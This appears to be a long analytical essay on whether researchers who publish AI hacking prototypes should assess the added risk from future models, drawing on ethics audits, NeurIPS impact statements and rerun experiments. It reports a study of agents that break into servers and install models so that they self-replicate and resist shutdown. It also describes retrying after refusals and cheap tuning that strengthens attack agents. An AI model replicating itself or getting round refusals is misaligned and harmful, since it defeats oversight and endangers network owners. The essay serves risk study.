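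Many criminals will learn little from being told only whether future models will make an attack tool more or less dangerous. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, they already use underground forums to trade tools and discuss which AI models to adopt. But these discussions also show that they are generally skeptical of AI's usefulness for attacks, and a careful paper with good evidence might change their minds.

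In a paper about a working system, it is also difficult to say how the risk will change without telling attackers how to improve the tool. Reviewers expect authors to analyze why their prototype failed, and other researchers need that analysis to build better tools for defenders. Keeping the faults out of the ethics section protects nobody if the results section lists them in detail, and removing them from both would make the paper worse.

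Sharing an assessment privately is difficult because a general-purpose agent has no single vendor to warn. A company could respond to a private warning by adjusting the safeguards on its closed model, but it can do nothing about an open-weight model that attackers already have. Many of the people who need the warning administer separate networks, and there are too many of them to warn in secret.

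Secrecy also has drawbacks, because readers can't check a forecast if they can't see its basis. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Announcing that a paper omits a dangerous finding may attract similar interest. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it didn't exist, since the benefits of the information can far outweigh its harms.

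If a paper comes with working code, a general sentence about better models adds little to what the code already gives attackers. The objection that such assessments help attackers is stronger when the authors withhold the code, because a precise diagnosis of the tool's limitations might be the most useful part of the paper to someone building a similar tool.

### Risk that comes from the model or from a rival

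Some authors would say that the assessment is somebody else's job. Cochise's harness is small, and a strong model could probably write something similar on request. If the danger comes from the model, the company that built it is better placed to assess the risk. Unlike a prototype's developers, that company can test the next model before release and refuse dangerous requests.

This is a good argument for making AI companies assess their models, but no company can test a model in every harness people later build around it. After analyzing misuse, Anthropic predicted that the harness would become the main thing distinguishing the most dangerous attackers, because it lets a model chain steps together. That conclusion is convenient for a company that sells models, but researchers can check it by changing the harness and the model separately.

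Happe and colleagues want developers of models with offensive abilities to restrict access and verify customers. They want tool-makers to publish a review of what their harness can and can't refuse to do, including the threats that could arise when other people modify it. They also point out that other people build on academic prototypes, so a small research tool can become part of something larger.

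If a harness adds nothing, the rates p and q are equal, and the added harm and added benefit are both zero. Authors could support the claim that their harness adds nothing by comparing its results with those of the same model in an off-the-shelf agent, and that comparison would already be a large part of an assessment.

Other authors would argue that a rival group was about to publish the same tool. In the invented example, criminals had 85 successful attacks over three years with the published prototype and would have had 65 without it. Suppose a rival would have released an identical tool at the start of the second year. Criminals would then have had 80 successes without the original group's release (0, 20 and 60 in the three years), so that group can say it added only 5. The rival can say it added none because the tool was already public, even though the two groups together added 20.

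This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose as if they were deciding for the whole field. They also warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone, because many less skilled groups would benefit from a paper that a state's hackers may not need.

Authors who still lower their estimate of harm because a rival would have released the same tool should lower their estimate of benefits in the same way. If criminals would have had an identical tool a year later, so would small companies that wanted to test their own networks.

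### A paragraph that fits every paper

If a conference required an assessment, authors could comply most quickly by writing a sentence such as "as models improve, the benefits and risks of our system may grow". This is true of almost every attack prototype, so readers would learn nothing from it about a particular one. Reviewers could still mark the requirement as met, and authors might think less about future risk than if the conference had not required an assessment.

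Critics can take much of this argument from Happe and Cito, who warn that an ethics statement "is not an ethics practice" and predict that authors will be able to satisfy most of the new conference rules by documenting harms without reducing them. The same criticism applies to their own item on future models, which they list among the requirements to document and discuss, separately from those meant to prevent abuse. An author could fully meet that requirement without changing anything about the release.

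If every paper on attack prototypes included a neat paragraph on future models, the field might look more careful than it is. Goldstein and Sastry raise a similar worry about the tests that AI companies run on their own models. They note that companies could design these tests to reassure regulators, and that self-regulation can weaken public support for stricter rules.

Happe and Cito suggest asking of any ethics statement what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm the authors accept. For future models, authors would have to say which of their safeguards would stop working and what they have done about it. Those who rely on a provider's refusals would have to consider open-weight models. Those who released their code because the agent rarely succeeds would have to say whether they would still release it if the agent usually succeeded.

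Those questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase, though a determined author could do so. If the only requirement is a paragraph, authors will probably write one and do little else. Machine-learning conferences have already tried requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so there is some evidence on what such requirements achieve.

### Warnings as publicity

Authors can also exaggerate future risks, because a prototype that solves a few exercises sounds more important if it is presented as the forerunner of something much more dangerous. Nordmann noticed this in medicine, where ethicists worried that nanotechnology would reveal many diseases that nobody could treat. He thought this worry was popular because it flattered the researchers by assuming that their diagnostic tools would work.

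Commercial motives add to the problem. Saxe jokes that predictions of exponential growth in attacks sometimes end with advice to buy the speaker's product. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, AI companies have also encouraged speculation by announcing models that can carry out cyber operations without human help. Academic authors compete for attention too, and publicity about a promising method of attack creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

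Authors can benefit just as much from reassuring readers, though, because a prototype that seems too weak for real misuse is easier to publish. A rule against forecasts would remove only the alarming ones, since few people recognize "our agent is not yet dangerous" as a forecast.

Papers would do better to hold their warnings to the same standard as their results. If the authors tested on a practice network, they should limit the claim to similar networks. They can also state in advance what would show them wrong, such as a much stronger model getting no further than the old one. RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out what defenders gain from AI, so a warning should cover both attack and defense. Authors would also gain less publicity from an assessment if every paper on attack prototypes had to include one.

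### Objections to any assessment

Many of these objections apply only to bad assessments. Reviewers can ask authors to remove an unsupported claim that results on a practice network would carry over to a bank, or to discuss their own safeguards instead of using a stock sentence. Reviewers already ask for corrections to weak experiments without concluding that security papers should have no experiments.

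Even good assessments take up pages and attention, which is a reason to keep them in proportion to what a prototype adds to existing tools. If it does no better than an off-the-shelf agent with the same model, the comparison that shows this may be almost enough. A prototype that outperforms every public tool deserves a much fuller assessment.

The risk of helping attackers is the only objection that gets stronger as the assessment gets better, because a more accurate diagnosis is more useful to an attacker. But it applies only to publishing the details. Authors can do the whole analysis, use it to decide what to release and when, and publish only part of it. If they skip the analysis, they still have to decide whether to release the code, and they will probably assume that future users will have the same models as they do.

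## Audits of what published papers say

Few researchers who publish an attack prototype discuss how a stronger model would change its risk. The main evidence is an audit with two versions. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed what the creators of 15 prototypes had written about ethics. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the 2026 version, covers 54 papers and is the basis for their checklist. Older evidence comes from machine learning, where a large conference once required every author to write about the consequences of their work.

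### How the larger audit worked

The 54 papers appeared between 2023 and 2026. Happe and Cito found 35 of them by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 by following citations. Scopus mainly covers journals and conference proceedings, but many papers on AI attack agents circulate first as preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Following citations can turn up some preprints, but it favors papers that other researchers have already noticed. Both searches could easily miss a recent preprint from a little-known group, and they would miss a tool released as code without a paper. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the field.

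Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions, including whether the authors recognize that their work is dual-use, whether they report a concrete countermeasure, and whether they protect their own laboratory. The fourth dimension is future capability. One person did most of the scoring, with two language models as a check.

Language models are a weaker check on the human coder than a second human reader would have been. A model may flag a sentence about future models that a tired person skipped, but it uses the same definitions as the person who wrote them. If a definition is ambiguous, the models may repeat the human coder's interpretation without showing that another was possible. This matters for the fourth dimension, where the scoring rules don't make clear how much analysis they require.

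Even so, the main result on future capability would hold despite many coding errors. Only two of the 54 papers got full marks, which required considering how future models might increase harm, and seven got half marks. If a more generous reader gave full marks to all seven, the total would rise to nine papers, or 17 percent. For half of the papers to get full marks, the coder would also have to have missed a warning about harm in 18 of the 45 papers that got nothing.

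### Few authors mention misuse with future models

Those 45 papers do not discuss future models. The seven with half marks mention only that better models will improve their prototypes. Only AutoAttacker and RedTeamLLM, which present attack prototypes, also acknowledge that better models could lead to more abuse. Even full marks do not prove that a paper assessed this risk carefully.

The scores on other dimensions show how unusual this is:

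| What the authors do | Papers (of 54) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protect their own laboratory during the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| Recognize that the work is dual-use | 31 | 57% |
| Mention future models at all | 9 | 17% |
| Report a concrete countermeasure | 8 | 15% |
| Mention that future models could increase abuse | 2 | 4% |

Only nine papers mention future models, so at least 22 of the 31 that recognize dual use don't. Those papers acknowledge that someone could misuse their prototypes but don't discuss how the danger might grow, so a failure to consider misuse at all can't explain why they leave out future models.

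The same kind of subtraction shows that in at least 41 papers, researchers protected their own laboratory but reported no concrete countermeasure. Protecting the laboratory is probably the easier habit to form. An isolated practice network is a convenient place to run an experiment, and it spares researchers the embarrassment or legal trouble of an agent attacking somebody else's computers. Harm after publication falls on strangers, usually much later, and the researchers may never hear about it.

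The field's traditions may also have contributed. Happe and colleagues describe long-running debates in penetration testing about how to disclose flaws, how to release tools and whether to teach people to attack systems. In the disclosure debate, one side wanted to publish flaws immediately to force vendors to act, while the other wanted to warn the vendor privately and publish after a fix. Writers on teaching concluded that defenders need to learn attack techniques, and proposed safeguards such as codes of conduct, supervision and certification. People in these debates could mostly assume that what a flaw or tool could do was fixed, and argue about who should have it and when. A researcher who learned ethics from these debates would have had little practice in asking whether a tool might become stronger by itself.

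No one had asked most of these authors to consider future models. Happe and Cito applied their new item to papers from as early as 2023, so a score of zero reflects what researchers chose to write and doesn't mean they broke a rule.

Happe and Cito's own record is similar. Five of the 54 prototypes, including Cochise, are connected to them. None of the five got full marks for future capability, and most got no marks. Scoring their own work is an obvious conflict of interest, but there is no sign that they favored themselves on this dimension. Their low scores also make it harder to conclude that researchers who leave out future capability don't care about it, since Happe and Cito went on to propose requiring it. They may not have thought of it as something that belonged in a paper.

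### Why the two versions do not show a trend

In the 2025 version, 13 of the 15 prototypes (87 percent) had creators who mentioned ethical considerations. In 2026, 57 percent of papers acknowledged dual use. These figures count different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that security researchers became less careful within a year.

The two percentages measure different things, however. In 2025 Happe and Cito took any mention of ethical considerations as a sign that a paper's authors were aware of dual use. A year later they scored recognition of dual use separately from other kinds of ethical care. A paper whose only ethical remark is that the tests ran on an isolated network would raise the 2025 figure, though that remark doesn't show that its authors thought about criminals using the prototype.

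The two collections also contain different papers. The 2026 collection goes back to 2023, so it includes the period before the first version and doesn't represent a later generation of researchers. The 2025 figure is based on only 15 prototypes, so a single paper changes it by almost seven percentage points. To measure a trend, Happe and Cito would have to score all the papers by the same rules and group them by year of publication. With 54 papers over four years, each group would average 13 or 14 papers, enough to detect a large change but not a modest one.

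The 2025 version is more useful for learning what reasons authors gave. The creators of three prototypes argued that their systems were not yet sophisticated enough to cause concern. A paper that made only this argument would get no credit for future capability in the 2026 scoring, although "not yet" suggests that the situation will change.

The main motives Happe and Cito found in the 15 papers were to give more organizations access to penetration testing and to prepare defenders for attackers who use AI. Both depend on AI attack tools working well enough to matter, so an author who cites them for a weak prototype is assuming that models will improve.

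### What authors wrote when a conference required it

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them. A year later the organizers replaced the section with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society.

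*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted in 2020. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, and few research groups could afford to assign people to that.

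To find out how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement, Ashurst and colleagues counted everything longer than 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter statements, 74 of which were ambiguous. They judged that the authors had opted out in 185 papers, or 10 percent. The rate was 25 percent for theoretical papers and only 2 percent for papers on applications, where the possible uses are easier to see. Most theorists wrote something even though they were allowed not to.

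A requirement gets most authors to write a statement, but the statements may be one-sided. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, along with 1.3 words for strengths and 0.6 for limitations. They call this a crude measure, and it probably understates how much authors wrote about benefits. For example, a sentence saying that a method could be useful in hospitals describes a benefit without using any of the words on the list.

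*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 statements, taken from papers in random order until new ones added few new themes. Some authors described only benefits or said outright that their work had no negative effects. Others wrote mostly about benefits and added a brief caveat near the end. One group ended its statement by saying that its method, like any that uses reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), might find military uses. That caveat would fit any reinforcement learning paper, just as a stock sentence about better models would fit any paper on AI attack tools.

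Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many authors left out the harms, so their study has no figure to compare with the two papers out of 54 in the security audit. They found mentions of efficiency in 30 percent of the statements, bias in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent and the environment in 10 percent. Many of these were familiar subjects in machine learning by 2020, so authors could draw on arguments that others had already worked out. Researchers who publish attack prototypes and want to discuss future models have had far fewer examples to follow.

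Nanayakkara and colleagues found another statement in which a group reasoned that its method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved existing capabilities without introducing a radically new one. Happe and Cito reason in much the same way about Cochise's small harness.

Authors also disagreed about how far ahead to look. Ashurst and colleagues report that some considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. That would be a poor choice for an attack prototype because, given the lag AISI measured, the assessment would end about when open-weight models might be able to replace the closed model the prototype needed at publication.

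The most obvious word for misuse, "malicious", appears 113 times in the 1,898 statements, so at most 6 percent of them contain it. Authors can describe misuse in other words, and Ashurst and colleagues did not try to measure how many did. Security researchers would probably write longer statements and mention misuse more often than most people who publish at NeurIPS, because a criminal use is much easier to imagine for an attack tool than for a new optimization method. But nothing suggests that they would be less inclined to dwell on benefits, and in the security audit, authors who mentioned future models usually mentioned only the improvement.

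The quality of the statements may reflect how little time authors gave them. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to the conference that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Many saw it as a burden, were unsure how anyone would assess it and would have liked examples. Some supporters of the requirement found the thinking itself the most valuable part, and 16 percent of respondents had asked someone outside their group for help. Fifty people can't represent a conference of this size, and those who answered may have cared more about ethics statements than those who didn't.

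### What published texts cannot show

In the survey, authors described what they had done, which provides information that the security audit and the two NeurIPS studies could not. Someone who reads only the published paper can't tell whether its authors never considered future models or considered them carefully and left the result out.

Authors can have good reasons for leaving this analysis out. Some may have withheld it because they thought a precise account of their prototype's limits would help attackers. They would get the same score of zero as authors who never considered the question. Authors might also have acted on the analysis, by holding back the code or delaying its release, without saying that they did so because they expected better models. Happe and Cito would then see the precaution, if the paper reports it, but not the forecast behind it.

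The audit misses groups that built a prototype, worried about what it could do with the next model, and decided not to publish. It also misses companies that keep their agents private. This makes researchers look less cautious than they are, because the most cautious decision leaves no paper to audit. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the figures can't be corrected.

Reviewers and editors influence the text too. A reviewer who regards claims about future models as guesswork can ask the authors to delete them, and a page limit can also lead authors to cut them. A reviewer can also demand an ethics section, which the authors then write in the last week before publication. Readers of the final paper can't tell whether concerns about misuse guided the project from the start or were added at the end.

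The NeurIPS 2020 figures hint that some broader impact sections grew between submission and publication. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the organizers as saying that most submitted papers had a section of about 100 words and roughly 9 percent had none. The sections in accepted papers, where they were mandatory, averaged 169 words. Some authors may have written more after acceptance, or papers with longer sections may have been more likely to get in. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the submitted and final versions of each paper.

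The conference's rules were also confusing. The organizers promised on one page not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who took the warning seriously had a reason to play down the harms. Security researchers face the same incentive wherever reviewers can reject a paper over its ethics. If they admit that next year's models could make their prototype dangerous, they give reviewers an argument for rejecting the paper. An audit can record that a paper lacks this admission, but it can't show whether fear of rejection is the reason.

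A paper's text can also overstate how carefully its authors considered risk. A fluent paragraph about future risk may have taken ten minutes to write and changed nothing about the release. Judging by what the NeurIPS authors said about their time, this could realistically happen with any section that a conference makes compulsory. The two papers that got full marks in the security audit may reflect more thought than the other 52, or just a different writing habit.

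To find out what researchers considered but left out of their papers, someone would have to ask them. Happe and colleagues' 2026 study of the ethics of attack agents instead starts from ethical theories and earlier literature. It is a good source of arguments about what researchers should consider, but it doesn't try to establish what they did consider. For five of the prototypes in their audit, Happe and Cito could explain better than any outsider what their own group discussed and why so little of it reached the papers. That would still be the experience of a single group with an unusual interest in ethics.

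Interviews with authors from many groups would be more informative, especially if the questions were about decisions rather than attitudes. An interviewer could ask when the group first discussed releasing the code, whether anyone brought up later models, and what the group would have done if the prototype had succeeded twice as often. The answers would need some checking against early drafts, correspondence with reviewers and code release dates, because in late 2026 few security researchers would like to admit that they hadn't expected models to improve.

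## Experiments that rerun a prototype with newer models

Authors who want to discuss future models need evidence of how a better model affects a prototype. But few researchers have rerun an attack tool after changing only the model.

### One harness, six closed models

The clearest example is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous abilities of AI systems. An AI agent had to break into a practice web server and install an AI model on it. A run succeeded only if the installed model answered requests. Air and colleagues were interested in agents that spread by copying themselves because shutting down a single machine can't stop them.

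The researchers tested three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Outsiders can't copy the parameters of those closed models, so the agents installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copies of themselves. All six models ran in the same simple harness and attacked the same server.

| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Rate | 95% interval | Rate if refusals count as failures |
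|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 2–18% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 8–31% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65–90% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0–8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0–4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20–50% | 15% |

In nine months, the Claude models went from 6 to 81 percent with no change to the harness. Someone who built the harness in May 2025 could truthfully have called it ineffective, but that description would have been badly out of date by February 2026.

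Air and colleagues tested the newest models first and then the older ones. That order could have disadvantaged the older models, since people tend to adjust a harness until it works with the model they are testing. Air and colleagues say they did no tuning for the task, which makes a large bias less likely.

### Wide intervals, refusals and easy targets

A 95 percent interval is the range of underlying success rates that fits the observed runs reasonably well. Air and colleagues plot intervals using Wilson's formula, a standard method, and the table applies it to their counts. The intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 overlap substantially, so the apparent improvement from 6 to 16 percent could be luck. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be luck. Even after 85 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be 4 percent, which matters if hundreds of people try the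 tool.

The intervals reflect only random variation between runs, not the choice of server or harness. A different server might have given quite different rates.

GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, which shows what it can do once it agrees to the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 15 percent, which is closer to what a user who tries once would experience. But an attacker can easily try again after a refusal. At 15 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would give about an 80 percent chance of at least one success, unless the provider noticed and closed the account.

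In the GPT series, the refusal rate rose with each release, from 6 to 33 to 56 percent, so a user who swapped in the newest model would have had a more capable agent that refused more often. Open-weight models also refused, though erratically, and users can remove those refusals. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, refused 77 of 124 runs against one server and none of 114 against another.

The targets were also easy. Each server had one deliberate flaw and no defenses, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agent was told where the server was. Air and colleagues expect that outside a laboratory, the main difficulty will be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs.

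The break-in was so easy that every closed model got full control of the server in 91 to 100 percent of the runs it did not refuse, which left little room for newer models to do better than older ones. Nearly all of the improvement came after the break-in, in moving the model's large files and getting them to run, which is closer to system administration than to hacking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that switching to a newer model can greatly raise a prototype's overall success rate, but poor evidence that newer models are better at breaking in.

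### Closed models as a forecast for open-weight ones

Air and colleagues ran the closed models partly to estimate an upper bound on what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up. This let them look ahead using only models that already exist. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, today's closed models roughly indicate what people will run privately next year.

"Upper bound" is too strong a term for it, though. The two newest closed models scored 81 and 33 percent, so the forecast depends heavily on which company's model the open-weight developers match. The bound is also temporary, since open-weight models will presumably pass Opus 4.6 at some point.

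The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model than Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. That is the same 33 percent as GPT-5.4, which was about two months old when Air and colleagues published. This suggests that open-weight models lag by less than the four to seven months AISI measured on other hacking tests. However, the two models' tasks were not quite the same. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own files, which are smaller than those GPT-5.4 had to move, and it ran in a different harness that gave the copying to a second agent.

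One pair of open-weight models does allow a clean comparison. Qwen3.5-35B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, are the same size and ran in the same harness on the same kind of processor. The older model succeeded in none of 25 runs and the newer one in 4 of 31. Because the newer model's weights are open, people can run it without renting access from a provider that could refuse them.

### Cochise a year later

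Cochise is more like the prototypes in the audit, and it attacks a practice company network, which is a harder target than a single web server. Happe and colleagues cite the 2026 Cochise paper for their figure of a 16- to 25-fold improvement.

The rates in that paper give a somewhat different range, about 17 to 41 times. In 2025 the agent took over 11 accounts in six two-hour runs, or about 0.9 an hour. In 2026, Happe and Cito measured 15.8 accounts an hour with Gemini 3 Flash and 37.8 with Claude Opus 4.7. The deviation between runs was more than half of each average, so an estimate of ten to fifty times is about as precise as the data allow.

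Accounts per hour can also multiply when a model reaches the last step only slightly more often, because an agent that takes over a domain gets every account in it at once. In 2025, professional penetration testers reviewed the logs and counted accounts under strict criteria. In the 2026 version, the agent records compromised accounts as it goes and a script analyzes the logs, so the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing.

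The bigger problem is that Happe and Cito rewrote the harness between the two papers. The 2025 version used one model to plan and another to carry out the plan, and the planner received the full output of every command. The newer planner gets a summary and looks up findings in a separate store. Any of these changes could have helped or hurt performance.

Running the old harness with a new model, and the new harness with the old models, would separate the effects of the harness and the model. The old harness is easy to recover because the 2025 paper records the exact version of the code that its runs used. But OpenAI can withdraw the old models, which would make the second set of runs impossible. Authors who want their prototype to be useful for measuring progress therefore have a reason to do these runs early.

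The average cost per account also fell, from $17.47 in 2025 to $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. Gemini captured fewer accounts per hour than Opus, but it captured the whole network as often, at a twelfth of the hourly cost. Lower costs help small companies that want to test their own defenses, but they also let an attacker with a fixed budget make many more attempts. The number of attempts N in the formula for added harm may therefore grow along with the success rate.

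### Subtracting the plain harness

Even a perfect rerun would measure only how dangerous the whole system has become. To judge the publication, an author also needs to know how well the same model does with a plain harness, meaning simple software that anyone could already download or write. The added risk per attempt is the success rate with the published harness minus the success rate with the plain one, which is p − q in the formula N × (p − q) × D.

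When published, a hypothetical prototype succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and the same model in a plain harness succeeds in 2 percent. Two years later, with a much better model in both, the rates are 80 and 70 percent.

| | Published harness | Plain harness | Difference | Share of successes due to the published harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At publication | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 90% |
| Two years later | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 12.5% |

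The total risk has quadrupled, but the part the paper is responsible for has fallen by almost half. Most of the 80 percent of attacks that now succeed would have succeeded without the paper, so an author who looked only at that figure would overestimate the harm done by publishing.

The paper could still be harmful. If people make 100 attempts a year both times, the harness accounts for 18 extra successes at first and 10 later. If attempts grow to 1,000 a year because the tools have become so effective, the later figure rises to 100. In this example, the harness adds more successes than it did at first once attempts exceed 1.8 times their original number.

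The difference can also grow before it shrinks. It is close to zero with a very weak model, because both harnesses fail, and with an extremely strong one, because both succeed, so it has to peak somewhere in between. If an intermediate model in the invented case had scored 60 percent in the published harness and 25 percent in the plain one, the added risk would have risen from 18 points to 35 before falling to 10. An author who tests a single model can't tell whether the peak is still to come, which is a good argument for testing at least two models of different strength in both harnesses.

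Happe and Cito have some evidence of this kind from pilot runs of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for programming tasks, on the practice network that Cochise attacks. It managed the first break-ins but did not go on to a multi-stage takeover of the network. They present this as an observation about one harness and one unnamed model at one point in time, and they expect models to need less software as they improve.

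The pilot fits awkwardly with the paper's ethics section, which attributes Cochise's offensive ability to the models and not to the prototype. If a plain harness stalled where Cochise continued, Cochise added something, but how much is unclear without knowing whether both used the same model. The ethics section's claim may well be true of the strongest models by now, and a small table of results for both harnesses with both models would show whether it is.

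Success rates also don't measure speed. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) presents NeuroSploit, a newer harness for attacks on the same practice network. It cuts off attempts that run too long and has the agent try something else, because Cochise had got stuck on fruitless lines of attack. Once plain harnesses succeed almost every time, the main benefit of a published harness may be that it saves time and money. The time saved would still matter, because slow attacks give defenders longer to notice.

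The NeuroSploit paper also shows how easily authors can credit a harness with a model's work. It contrasts its broad results with those of Cochise, which it describes as demonstrating only account takeover. That description fits Cochise's 2025 results with o1 and GPT-4o, but with 2026 models Cochise took over entire domains.

A harness can also reduce some risks. NeuroSploit checks for authorization before the agent changes anything, using code that the model can't edit, though its makers concede that no system can claim to be impossible to bypass. Such checks would make accidents less likely, so the subtraction would come out negative for accidental harm. They do little against a criminal who has the code and can delete them.

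### Incalmo and the models that caught up with it

The most striking real example of the subtraction is Incalmo, a harness for attacking networks of many machines, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. The model gives general instructions, and specialized software turns them into concrete commands. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each.

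According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025), models using Incalmo had at least partial success on nine of the ten networks and completed the attack on five. Two small models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2 Flash, were among those that completed five, while larger models without the harness failed entirely. The formula uses success rates per attempt, so these counts of networks can't be put into it directly. But q was about zero, and practically all of the ability came from the harness.

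An author assessing Incalmo in early 2025 might have forecast either that better models would make it far more dangerous or that they would stop needing it. Anthropic's later tests support the second forecast, at least for the strongest models. In a 2026 post, the company reported that Claude models could now carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines with standard open-source tools, where earlier generations had needed a custom toolkit. The newer models did not succeed on every network, so a special harness could still have helped.

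Let p be the rate with Incalmo and q the rate with ordinary tools. Within about a year, q had risen well above zero. Incalmo's share of the danger fell while the total danger grew, as in the invented case. No one has published a run of Incalmo with the same newer models on the same networks, so the size of the remaining difference between p and q is unknown.

A harness probably keeps making a difference for longer with small models. Happe and Cito cite work in which a harness's extra layers improved smaller models' performance on tasks involving many machines. They give this as a reason to keep building harnesses, since organizations worried about privacy want models they can run themselves. Criminals also have reasons to want such models. A harness that no longer adds anything to the best closed model might still make a small open-weight model dangerous, and no provider can monitor that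 combination. So authors who argue that models have overtaken their harness should say which models they mean.

Harnesses still mattered for some closed models in 2026. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far they got in attacks on a test network. Claude Mythos led with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the firm then paired Sonnet 5 with an attack harness, and the result cast doubt on its ranking. A ranking of models in one plain harness is therefore an unreliable guide to how dangerous each would be in a prototype.

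### Cheap improvements by users

The experiments described so far left the published harness unchanged, but users can modify it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues in a Princeton-led group, tested how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an existing agent. The researchers let the agent try more often and for longer, refined its instructions, and trained the model further on its own successful attempts. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor raised the agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent relative to its starting level, without help from a stronger model.

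The gain is relative, so it would raise a 50 percent success rate to about 70 percent, but a 5 percent rate only to about 7. Eight hours on one such processor would cost only about $20 to $32, based on the rental price of $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for two.

The result matters for any rerun with a newer model. A rerun with an unchanged harness measures what users would get without adapting the harness, but someone who wants the tool to work will spend an afternoon adapting it. Air and colleagues didn't optimize their harness for any open-weight model and think that doing so could raise success rates, so their figures, too, probably underestimate what a determined user would get.

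These cheap improvements also work on other agents, including a plain harness. They raise both p and q, and an author can't assume that the difference between the two will grow. They do undermine reassurance based on a low total success rate. "Our agent succeeds in only 15 percent of attempts" describes one configuration at one time, and changing the model is only one of several ways to raise that rate.

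### Flat scores and sudden jumps

Past reruns are more useful for predicting the next model's effect when progress is regular, but in these experiments it was quite irregular.

Scores on a long attack can stay near zero and then rise sharply because the agent has to get every step right. If an attack has eight steps and the agent has a 60 percent chance of success at each, it completes the whole attack in under 2 percent of runs. At 80 percent per step it completes 17 percent, and at 95 percent, 66 percent. The success rate per step rises by a similar amount each time, but the completion rate rises by about 15 points and then by about 50. Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism.

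Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones per run, which showed much more progress between models than the final scores did. Opus 4.5 finished the task only a little more often than Opus 4, in 16 percent of runs against 6 percent. But it copied the model's files in 86 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4, and launched the copy in 70 percent, compared with 11 percent. Because Opus 4.5 could already get past most of the obstacles, an author who reported how far the agent got, as well as how often it finished, could reasonably have said in November 2025 that the next model might do much better.

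There was no such warning in the GPT series. GPT-5.1 copied the files in 26 percent of runs, down from 43 percent for GPT-5, and launched the copy once in 85 runs. Four months later, GPT-5.4 finished a third of its runs, although the earlier milestones had suggested that the series was standing still or getting worse.

Average progress over many tasks is more predictable than progress on a single prototype. Air and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. They also cite AISI, which measured a rise from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025 on tests of self-replication skills. On METR's trend, a model that can finish five-hour tasks today would be followed eight months later by one that can finish twenty-hour tasks. But METR measures mostly software work, and models might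 take much longer than the trend suggests to break into a particular practice network, or do it sooner. The trend is a better basis for saying "probably within a year or so" than for predicting any one prototype's score.

In mid-2026, government evaluators tested open-weight models on a simulated attack against a network of about 20 machines, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, which the evaluators called the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

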